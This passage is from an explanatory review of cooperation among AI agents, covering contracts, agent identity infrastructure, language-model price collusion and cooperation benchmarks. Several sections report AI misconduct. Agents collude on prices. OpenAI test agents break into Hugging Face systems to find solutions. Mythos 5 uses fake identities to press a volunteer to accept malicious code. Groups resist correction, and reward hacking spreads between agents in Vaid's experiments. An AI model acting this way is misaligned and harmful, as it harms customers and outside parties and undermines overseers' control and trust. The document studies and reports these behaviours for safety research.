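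They group the possible states of the world into cells, where a cell contains states that the contract cannot tell apart. A cell is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states. The contract has to apply one rule to the whole cell, so that rule will be wrong in some of them. The cooperation gap of a mechanism *M* is the average welfare it fails to achieve:

Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\*(ω) − *W*ₘ(ω)]

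Here *W*\*(ω) is the highest total payoff possible in state ω, and *W*ₘ(ω) is the total in the best equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach under the mechanism. The theorem assumes that, with positive probability, the state is one where no best outcome is an equilibrium. In such states *W*ₘ(ω) is below *W*\*(ω), and it cannot exceed *W*\*(ω) in any other state, so the average gap between them is above zero.

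The result follows almost directly from the assumption, so it matters when the assumption is true. Huang and colleagues show that the assumption holds in a strict social dilemma if defection leaves no evidence, or if the temptation to defect is larger than any penalty the designer can impose.

The case without evidence is easier to follow with numbers. In the games that Huang and colleagues designed, each player chooses high or low effort as well as whether to cooperate. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma above, and multiplied by six to avoid fractions, their formula gives these payoffs when both cooperate:

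| | Second player: high effort | Second player: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| First player: high effort | 16, 16 | 13, 18 |
| First player: low effort | 18, 13 | 12, 12 |

Since nobody can verify effort, any payment for cooperating is the same in all four cells and can't affect the choice between them. If both players work hard, either can gain 2 by slacking, so the best outcome is not an equilibrium. But the players could settle on an equilibrium in which one works hard and the other slacks, for a total payoff of 31 instead of 32. The theorem guarantees some loss, but the loss may be very small.

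The assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant, or if payments can be unlimited and depend on the right outcome. Huang and colleagues discuss an objection by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole that parties who can predict their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate may be able to write a contract about payoffs that works as well as one describing every event. Other economists doubt that real parties can predict their payoffs or make that commitment.

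Huang and colleagues propose building agents that value others' welfare. A prosocial agent in their model maximises *u* + λ*W*, where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the total payoff and λ is the weight it gives to the total. In the table, slacking raises *u* by 2 and lowers *W* by 1, so both players will work hard if λ is at least 2. To make up for the missing clause in the contract, an agent would therefore have to be very generous, valuing the other's payoff at least two thirds as much as its own, which is also the level required in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

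They tested the idea with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's, and gave a third set neither instruction. This table shows the percentage of games in which the agents reached the best total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort.

| Agents' instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Contract enforced by code |
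|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Neither | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise group payoff | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |

Selfish agents with enforced contracts reached the maximum payoff about 60 percentage points less often than prosocial agents. When effort wasn't part of the game, the gap was 16 points, which could be due to chance. This fits the theory, although agents told to maximise the group's payoff would be expected to do so. The percentages also make the loss look larger than it was, because they count any result below the maximum as a failure. The selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63 per cent as much as prosocial agents without contracts.

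The middle row supports contracts more strongly than the overall conclusion does. Agents with neither instruction reached the best outcome almost nine times in ten with a contract, even when nobody enforced it. Without a contract, most of these models behaved as if they cared only about themselves. Making an agreement may have changed their behaviour in a way that payoffs alone don't explain.

Agents can't always rely on that effect, though. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested longer agreements that depended on future events. Agents broke them when it was convenient and often left out contingencies that ordinary language let them include. They also got less value from their contracts than a simple program that made concessions. Prohibiting violations in the prompt reduced them, but often made the agents' results substantially worse. *Commitment To Cooperation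 With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents writing their own contracts did poorly when the parties' positions were unequal.

Agents also write bad contracts when good ones are possible. In a second experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents shared a fish pond for several months and could agree to limit their catch. When the fish regrew at a known rate, the agents could have set an ideal quota, but they set quotas far too low and renegotiated in only 12.2 per cent of the rounds in which their contract was inefficient. As a result, enforced contracts did not increase the total catch. Unenforced contracts increased it by about 30 units, and making the agents prosocial increased it by about 120.

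One selfish agent can exploit prosocial agents and even cause the pond to collapse, so Huang and colleagues want ways to verify that an agent is prosocial before others deal with it. Their alternative to relying on rules would therefore still need a rule about who can take part.

### Identity, records and liability

Contracts and reputations also require agents to know whom they are dealing with. Chan and colleagues use "agent infrastructure" to mean the shared systems outside an agent that affect its dealings with others. These systems serve to link actions to those responsible, shape interactions, and deal with harm afterwards.

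The first function includes identity binding, which connects an agent to a person or company as a number plate connects a car to its owner. The identity needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could, for example, keep it and disclose it only for legal action. Identity binding would give a court someone to hold liable and evidence that an agent signed a contract on a particular person's behalf. Other agents could learn from certificates what tools an agent can use or how much autonomy it has, and in principle whether it has passed a test of prosociality.

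*Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation may fail to deter cheating by an agent that can cheaply abandon its identity and start again. Suppose strangers trust each other, cheats are always exposed, and each round is followed by another with probability *p*. An agent that cheats in every round gains 2 each time and pays *c* for a new identity whenever there is another round. Cheating stops being profitable when *pc* is at least 2, so if *p* is 0.9, a new identity would have to cost about 2.2. A deposit could impose that cost, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

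Much of this infrastructure is still missing. *TessIndex* (2026), which proposes a registry of agents and the tools they use, notes that current systems rely on agents' own claims about their abilities and can't trace authority from a person through an agent to each tool. Some parts would be useful immediately. For example, a firm that can undo its agent's mistakes benefits even if nobody else can. An agent's identity, however, is only useful if others recognise it.

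*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers build a market for agents before one emerges by accident. In one example, two holiday assistants want the same room. One gives up the room in return for a special currency, which it can later spend on something its user wants more. A separate currency might also help contain a crash among fast-moving agents before it spreads to the wider economy.

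Even under fair rules, users with more capable assistants would tend to get better deals. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single company or government decides how closely the agents' economy is tied to the human one. The people who would design the rules therefore have to solve a cooperation problem among themselves first.

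## The case that better cooperators can do more harm

Contracts and reputation systems work for whoever uses them, including the members of a cartel. The skills that make an agent good at cooperating can also serve harmful ends, so researchers call them dual-use. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that understanding others also helps an agent deceive them, and that the ability to make binding commitments can make its threats credible.

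Suppose a seller would accept $1,000 for a piano, and the seller's agent works out from a buyer's messages that the buyer would pay up to $1,500. The agent now knows that a deal is possible and can propose $1,250. It can also use the same inference to hold out for $1,490 or invent a rival bidder.

Commitment has the same problem, because a developer who gives agents the power to make fair commitments also lets them make extortionate ones. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both players earned 3 when one committed to cooperate only if the other did. But that player could instead commit to cooperating only 40 per cent of the time when the other cooperates, and never when the other defects. The other player still does better by cooperating, which earns 1.2 on average instead of 1, while the committed player averages 4.2.

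### Differential progress

The foundation's answer is differential progress, in which research advances skills that raise welfare in a wide range of settings faster than skills that also help agents deceive, manipulate or disempower others. The distinction is a matter of degree, so a skill can qualify even if it could do some harm.

Surrogate goals clearly belong on the favoured side, because they reduce the damage from threats without making anyone better at threatening. So does research on how models acquire goals such as spite, which the Cooperative AI Foundation funds Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk to do, because a less spiteful agent is better in almost any setting. Training a model to bluff convincingly belongs on the other side, because a bluff works only by misleading somebody.

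Many projects are harder to classify. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University has a grant to build agents that quickly learn the norms and preferences of unfamiliar partners. His project will test whether these agents can resist exploitation, but that resistance would protect the agents, not outsiders. An agent that learns a group's conventions quickly could join a cartel as easily as a hospital team. Another grant, to Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard, supports AI tools for negotiators in humanitarian crises, but the armed groups they negotiate with could use similar tools.

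It therefore seems easier to separate good motives from harmful ones than to do the same for abilities. But an agent with a good motive may still do harm if it cares about its partners and ignores everyone else.

The foundation also funds research on measuring harmful capabilities. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, received 639,830 Swedish kronor for a project in 2025 and 2026 to develop practical measures of AI systems' coercive capabilities and model the risks at different capability levels. Developers need to measure both cooperation and coercion to tell whether a training method improves cooperation faster. But according to the foundation's summary of the project, some abilities behind coercion, such as making commitments credible, are also essential for cooperation. A high score for coercive capability would therefore be a reason to examine a model more closely,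 but not necessarily to remove the abilities behind the score.

### Prices above the competitive level

Price collusion is the best-studied example of harmful cooperation between programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no information about the market.

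Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). An estimate predicts the total profit, now and later, from charging price a after the recent prices s. Once the program has charged a price and earned a profit π, it updates the relevant entry:

New Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × the highest Q available next]

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. Because s includes the rival's recent prices, the program can learn to respond to a price cut.

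The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopoly would charge but well above the competitive level, which is the equilibrium of a single round. If one seller cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Economists look for this kind of punishment because programs can also charge high prices by failing to learn what is profitable. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew but was still substantial with three or four.

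The learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds. If the programs set one price a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that newer methods can reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks for software that changes its price every minute. However, the programs punished a one-round price cut enough to make it unprofitable in only 36 per cent of the simulations.

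Language models don't need this training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was also an AI system. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

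The agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions made a large difference. When the instructions repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, the sellers' profits came close to those of a monopoly. When the instructions instead mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the average price was 1.69, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

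The agents charged high prices partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then charged substantially more. This is stronger evidence than the agents' own explanations, because only the notes had changed.

In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the wording that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, and profits were a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Models therefore still colluded after two years of progress in AI, but no more strongly than before, since GPT-4 had earned close to monopoly profits with the same wording.

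Other experiments show how much the result depends on the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of sellers, all using a small DeepSeek model. Two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach stable collusion and four took 542, while five never reached it within 1,000 rounds.

The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets where sellers offer identical products and the cheapest seller wins all the customers. Most ordinary learning programs move towards the competitive price there. Language models kept prices high when they saw all past prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round. When two such agents saw only summaries and revised their pricing about every 25 rounds, they moved towards the competitive price. A regulator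 who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on the German petrol stations mentioned earlier. The research found that in markets with two competitors, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This suggests that prices rose because the programs interacted, not just because each station got better at pricing. Companies are now starting to use language models for pricing too, and Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta, have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

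Agents that can talk may also collude openly. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in its simulated vending business. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the model later wrote in its private reasoning that "my pricing coordination worked".

### Agents that coordinated without permission

The agents in the pricing experiments were at least supposed to make money for their owners. In two incidents in July 2026, agents coordinated against the wishes of the people running them.

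The larger one was the OpenAI incident described earlier, in which agents taking a cybersecurity test communicated through an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR, which investigated with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

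Very hard tasks seem to have encouraged the agents to work together. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. OpenAI also thinks that training its models to share work through an official tool made them more likely to improvise a tool of their own.

Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. OpenAI's staff noticed some of this activity, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't recognise its significance. The company had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In later tests with the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI concluded that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic"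 but can create risks.

The other incident involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 during tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

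Coordination was a smaller part of this incident. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found these messages and used the accounts. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and some tasks appeared to have no permitted solution, though they did. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and can't yet tell whether the agents knew they were acting outside a simulation.

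Both incidents show that current models can find one another and divide up work without anyone arranging it. Because they happened under unusual conditions, they don't show how often agents would coordinate like this in ordinary use. People could also exploit this ability to coordinate. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects attackers to begin deliberately using "offensive agent collectives."

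### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Developers mostly test models one at a time. Anderson argues that this is inadequate because a group may lack a safety property that all its members have, and may have a dangerous ability that none of them has. He cites research showing that agents can collectively resist correction even when each accepts it individually.

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a practical example. A hacking group used Claude to divide the campaign into tasks that looked harmless separately, then had other copies of Claude carry them out. Each copy could behave acceptably given what it saw, even though the copies were together attacking the group's targets.

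A group of agents is also harder to control when its members have different owners. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that firms sharing a platform can at least agree on common rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and some failures appear only across the whole population.

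The OpenAI incident is weaker evidence for this claim than it may seem. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group may have made their behaviour worse without being its original cause. An experiment can separate these effects by giving similar agents the same task and changing only what they see of other agents' work.

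### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording the design and predictions of each in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

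In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The results below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, and no statement of what would be accepted | 7 |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4 |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94 |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68 |
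| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34 |

Vaid found evidence that an accepted cheat can influence agents both by showing them that cheating is allowed and by showing them how to do it. When a lone agent read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, even though it had seen no example. Many agents also copied rejected cheats, which showed them how to cheat but not that it was allowed.

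The effect could outlast the original task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. This difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This is less reliable than the other comparisons, because a problem that is easy to cheat on would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated.

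Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning in the team's chat. In one experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning.

Tests of single agents can miss this problem. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of cheating unprompted, and 94 per cent of agents copy an accepted cheat when they see one. Tested alone, agents would cheat 1 per cent of the time. But in a team of 50, the chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, and most of the team would then copy the cheat.

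But models differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An agent can therefore learn from its teammates' work without adopting their misconduct. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with no honest way to pass, which probably made cheating more tempting than in ordinary work.

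The cheat could spread because these agents were willing to learn from shared work, and a team can't build on it without that willingness. Copying isn't quite the same as cooperating, though, because the agents gained nothing from each other's success.

### Who gains and who pays

Making agents less cooperative in response to these dangers would not have prevented the high prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, whose agents could not communicate and each pursued only its own profit. Cutting off communication would also have blocked the warnings that reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments.

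A better response is to ask who gains from a particular act of cooperation and who is harmed by it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes collusion as cooperation "in an undesired manner", but this doesn't specify who must object to it. In a market, the customers would object. They benefit by the value they get from the product minus what they pay. The demand formula that Fish and colleagues used lets us calculate how much of this benefit customers lose in each round when two sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

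| | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers' profit | 44.6 | 67.5 | +22.9 |
| Customers' benefit | 71.5 | 32.7 | −38.8 |
| Total | 116.1 | 100.2 | −15.9 |

A measure of cooperation that counted only the sellers would show an improvement of about half, but the same change is a loss once the customers are included. The skill is the same in both calculations, so differential progress can't work unless researchers count the people outside the agreement.

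Adding up gains and losses won't always show whether cooperation is acceptable. Many countries let workers bargain together over wages but forbid sellers to fix prices together, although both practices can raise costs for the other side. The distinction rests partly on people's views about fairness and power, which an agent can't infer from payoffs alone.

The parties to a profitable agreement also have little reason to consider the losses it causes outsiders. Regulators will often have to do that, and they need firms to take responsibility for what their agents do. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, warned companies that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

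## Do more capable models cooperate more?

More capable models do not always cooperate more. Capability does seem to help when restraint benefits even a selfish agent that looks far enough ahead. But when an agent gains by defecting, some stronger models cooperate more and others less. Tests on 2026 models show the same mixed pattern, with large differences between companies' models and between sets of instructions.

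### Sharing a fishery

The best evidence that more capable models cooperate more comes from GovSim, a simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see each other's catches and can discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 per agent, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river, use the same arithmetic. The instructions did not encourage greed or restraint.

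Each model had 15 runs, five in each version, and a run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months.

| Model | Successful runs (%) | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Eight others | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Most of the models in the last row used up the resource in the first month, which gave each agent about 20 tons. Catching 10 tons a month for a year would have given each agent 120 tons. Even if the other four had caught only 10 tons each in the first month, an agent that took all the rest would have ended up with only 60. These agents therefore failed to serve their own interests as well as each other's.

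Piatti and colleagues also tested the models on each skill separately. The rate at which a model chose a sustainable catch when acting alone accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time. No model made that choice more than about 30 per cent of the time, so the successful groups relied on discussion to agree on a limit. When the researchers stopped agents from talking, overuse rose by 22 per cent.

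A hint based on the question "what if everybody did that?" extended survival by four months on average. But the hint also included how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink, which saved the agents a calculation and may have mattered more than the moral question. A replication by Silverio and colleagues (2026), *Reproducibility Study*, found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. Newer models seem to need the numbers less, according to van Erven and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*.

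The original GovSim scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models on a version of the fishery, with five runs per model. In this version, each agent also had to catch seven units a round or draw on its savings, and it starved if it could do neither. In the standard setting, the lake could comfortably feed every agent.

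| Model | Runs lasting all 12 rounds (%) | Runs lasting all 12 rounds with nobody starving (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 80 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 60 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 0 |

On average, 72.5 per cent of runs lasted to the end. The rise from GPT-4o's 53.3 per cent may overstate progress, because the older figure includes the pasture and river versions, which models found harder. Among the newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and emptied the lake in less than three rounds on average. The larger model did better in the OpenAI and Anthropic pairs. However, the survival of the resource is an incomplete measure. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished, but fewer than two of the five were left at the end.

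Rehm also tested a lake that shrank until it could feed only four agents. The agents in this test could write laws and vote on them. Switching on extended reasoning raised the number of runs in which nobody starved from 1 of 40 to 11 of 40. In all 11, the group voted to expel at least one member.

Giving one agent more power can change how models rank. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool of money that doubled each round, up to a limit. When the agents had equal power, GPT-5 groups and GPT-4o groups both lasted 12 rounds in all five runs. Borah then made one agent a "king" that acted last and could take everything left. The GPT-4o groups still survived every run, but the GPT-5 groups always collapsed, after fewer than four rounds on average. A high score among equals therefore doesn't show that a model would leave enough for others if it could take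 everything.

### Understanding others and planning with them

Hu and colleagues' comparison of 41 models is the main evidence that ability at solitary tasks doesn't carry over to dealing with others. They tested models from the Qwen and LLaMA families, released between 2023 and 2025, on seven sets of questions. Four covered mathematics, coding and other knowledge. Two tested whether a model could work out what people believe or feel, and one tested planning in coordination games. The table shows the share of correct answers for some Qwen models. The last column averages the three parts of the planning test.

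| Model | Solitary tasks | Understanding others | Planning with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1, about 8 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-3, about 8 billion | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1, 72 billion | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

(Parameters are the learned numbers inside a model and a rough measure of its size.)

Between Qwen-1 and Qwen-3, the smaller models' errors fell by more than half on solitary tasks but by only a fifth on understanding others. The older models' higher starting score for understanding therefore doesn't fully explain the result.

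The planning results are less clear-cut than the title *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* suggests. Hu and colleagues describe little or no upward trend among models of about 72 billion parameters, but the Qwen models of that size rose from 0.39 to 0.52. Size also helped within a generation, with the smallest Qwen-3 model scoring 0.32 and the 32-billion-parameter version 0.54. General progress improved these skills, but more slowly and less reliably than it improved mathematics and coding.

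A model could also answer questions about interaction well and still interact poorly. The planning questions come from coordination games, where players share a goal, so a high score wouldn't show that a model could bargain with a rival or resist the temptation to defect.

Models with similar planning scores can differ greatly in how often they cooperate. Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored about 0.32 for planning in Hu and colleagues' results. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them, according to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). Across the wider set of models in that study, larger size had no consistent effect on cooperation.

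### Reasoning and free-riding

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which has made them much better at mathematics and coding. Two studies from 2025 found that they also behaved more selfishly.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning from the same four companies. Each model played several single-round games, 100 times each. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and in a four-player public goods game that doubled contributions.

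| Models (without reasoning / with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma (%) | Public goods game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude remained highly cooperative, and DeepSeek-V3 had little cooperation to lose.

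Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps. In the public goods game, its cooperation fell from 96 per cent with a single step to 33 per cent with 15. But GPT-4o had written the steps itself, and in one example, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". In such cases, the extra steps added a selfish goal as well as more analysis of the game.

Defection in a one-shot game isn't evidence of poor reasoning, because an agent that cares only about its own payoff is right to keep its money. But if the agent's owner wanted it to consider the other players, the same choice is a failure. Unless the instructions state the goal, the agent's choice doesn't show which case applies.

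Repeated games show how much selfishness can reduce a group's earnings. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but each additional o1 agent lowered the group's total. Playing together also made the GPT-4o agents less cooperative over time and the o1 agents more cooperative. Li and Shirado had told the agents only that future interactions were uncertain, so the o1 agents may not have taken into account that cooperating could earn them more later.

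*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, 2025) found that high-performing models in GovSim led weaker ones to behave more like them, so strong models don't always drag a group down. This fits the difference between the games, because a strong model in the fishery has a selfish reason to set a good example.

The other 2025 study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent got 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Members of one group could pay to reward or punish each other, and members of the other couldn't. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within each group, so if all seven agents joined the same group, a contributor got back less than a quarter of each token contributed. The instructions didn't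 tell the agents what to aim for.

The four models without reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in an earlier experiment. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding. The models without reasoning never did this, while o1-mini did it 69 per cent of the time and o1-preview 51 per cent.

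Free-riding left o1-mini agents with an average of 39.8 tokens a round, slightly less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. GPT-4o agents averaged 48.1, and full cooperation would have given everyone 52.

However, more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation in the study. The average contribution of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. Its earnings fell, though, as it relied more on punishment, which cost the punisher one token and the target three. These comparisons are weak because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and o3-mini's highest setting only once each. The models without reasoning also weren't earlier versions of the reasoning models, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

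Reasoning had almost no effect on cooperation in later paired comparisons. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 per cent of the time with or without reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. Reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more selfish, although it clearly did for several models in early 2025.

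### Models from 2026

Affonso found no single trend in cooperation among newer models. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over time, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. The larger and more recent GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Google's models became more cooperative, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, cooperated about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for Haiku. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or use of reasoning did. The 25 models differed much less on tests of coordination and strategic reasoning.

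Affonso suggests that post-training explains the differences between companies, which is plausible but untested, since the developers varied many things at once. A weakness of the comparison is that the nine strongest models played only against fixed programs, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, while the other 16 also played each other.

How often a model cooperates can depend on its partner, because many of these models reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated in the first round. After that, it cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time when its partner had just cooperated and 4.5 per cent when its partner had just defected. At those rates, over ten rounds, it would cooperate about 94 per cent of the time with a partner who always cooperated and 14 per cent with one who always defected. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its partner did.

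Other newer reasoning models also distinguish between partners. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones, according to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026). A model that responds this way can sustain cooperation without letting others exploit it, so it would be a mistake to count every defection against it.

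Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play, so a selfish player had no reason to cooperate in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in earlier rounds but never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round 57 per cent of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it didn't apply the reasoning that would lead it to defect. In this round, Gemini seems to reason better strategically than Claude, but it cooperates less.

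Instructions can matter as much as the model. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined strategies that four newer models produced under different prompts. Cooperation ranged from 88 to 100 per cent when both players' prompts were neutral, and from 0 to 41 per cent when both were aggressive. This helps explain why nearly every model defected in CoopEval when nothing rewarded cooperation, since Tewolde and colleagues had told them all to maximise their own points. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compared eight models and found that ability didn't predict cooperation, even when the models lost nothing by helping others.

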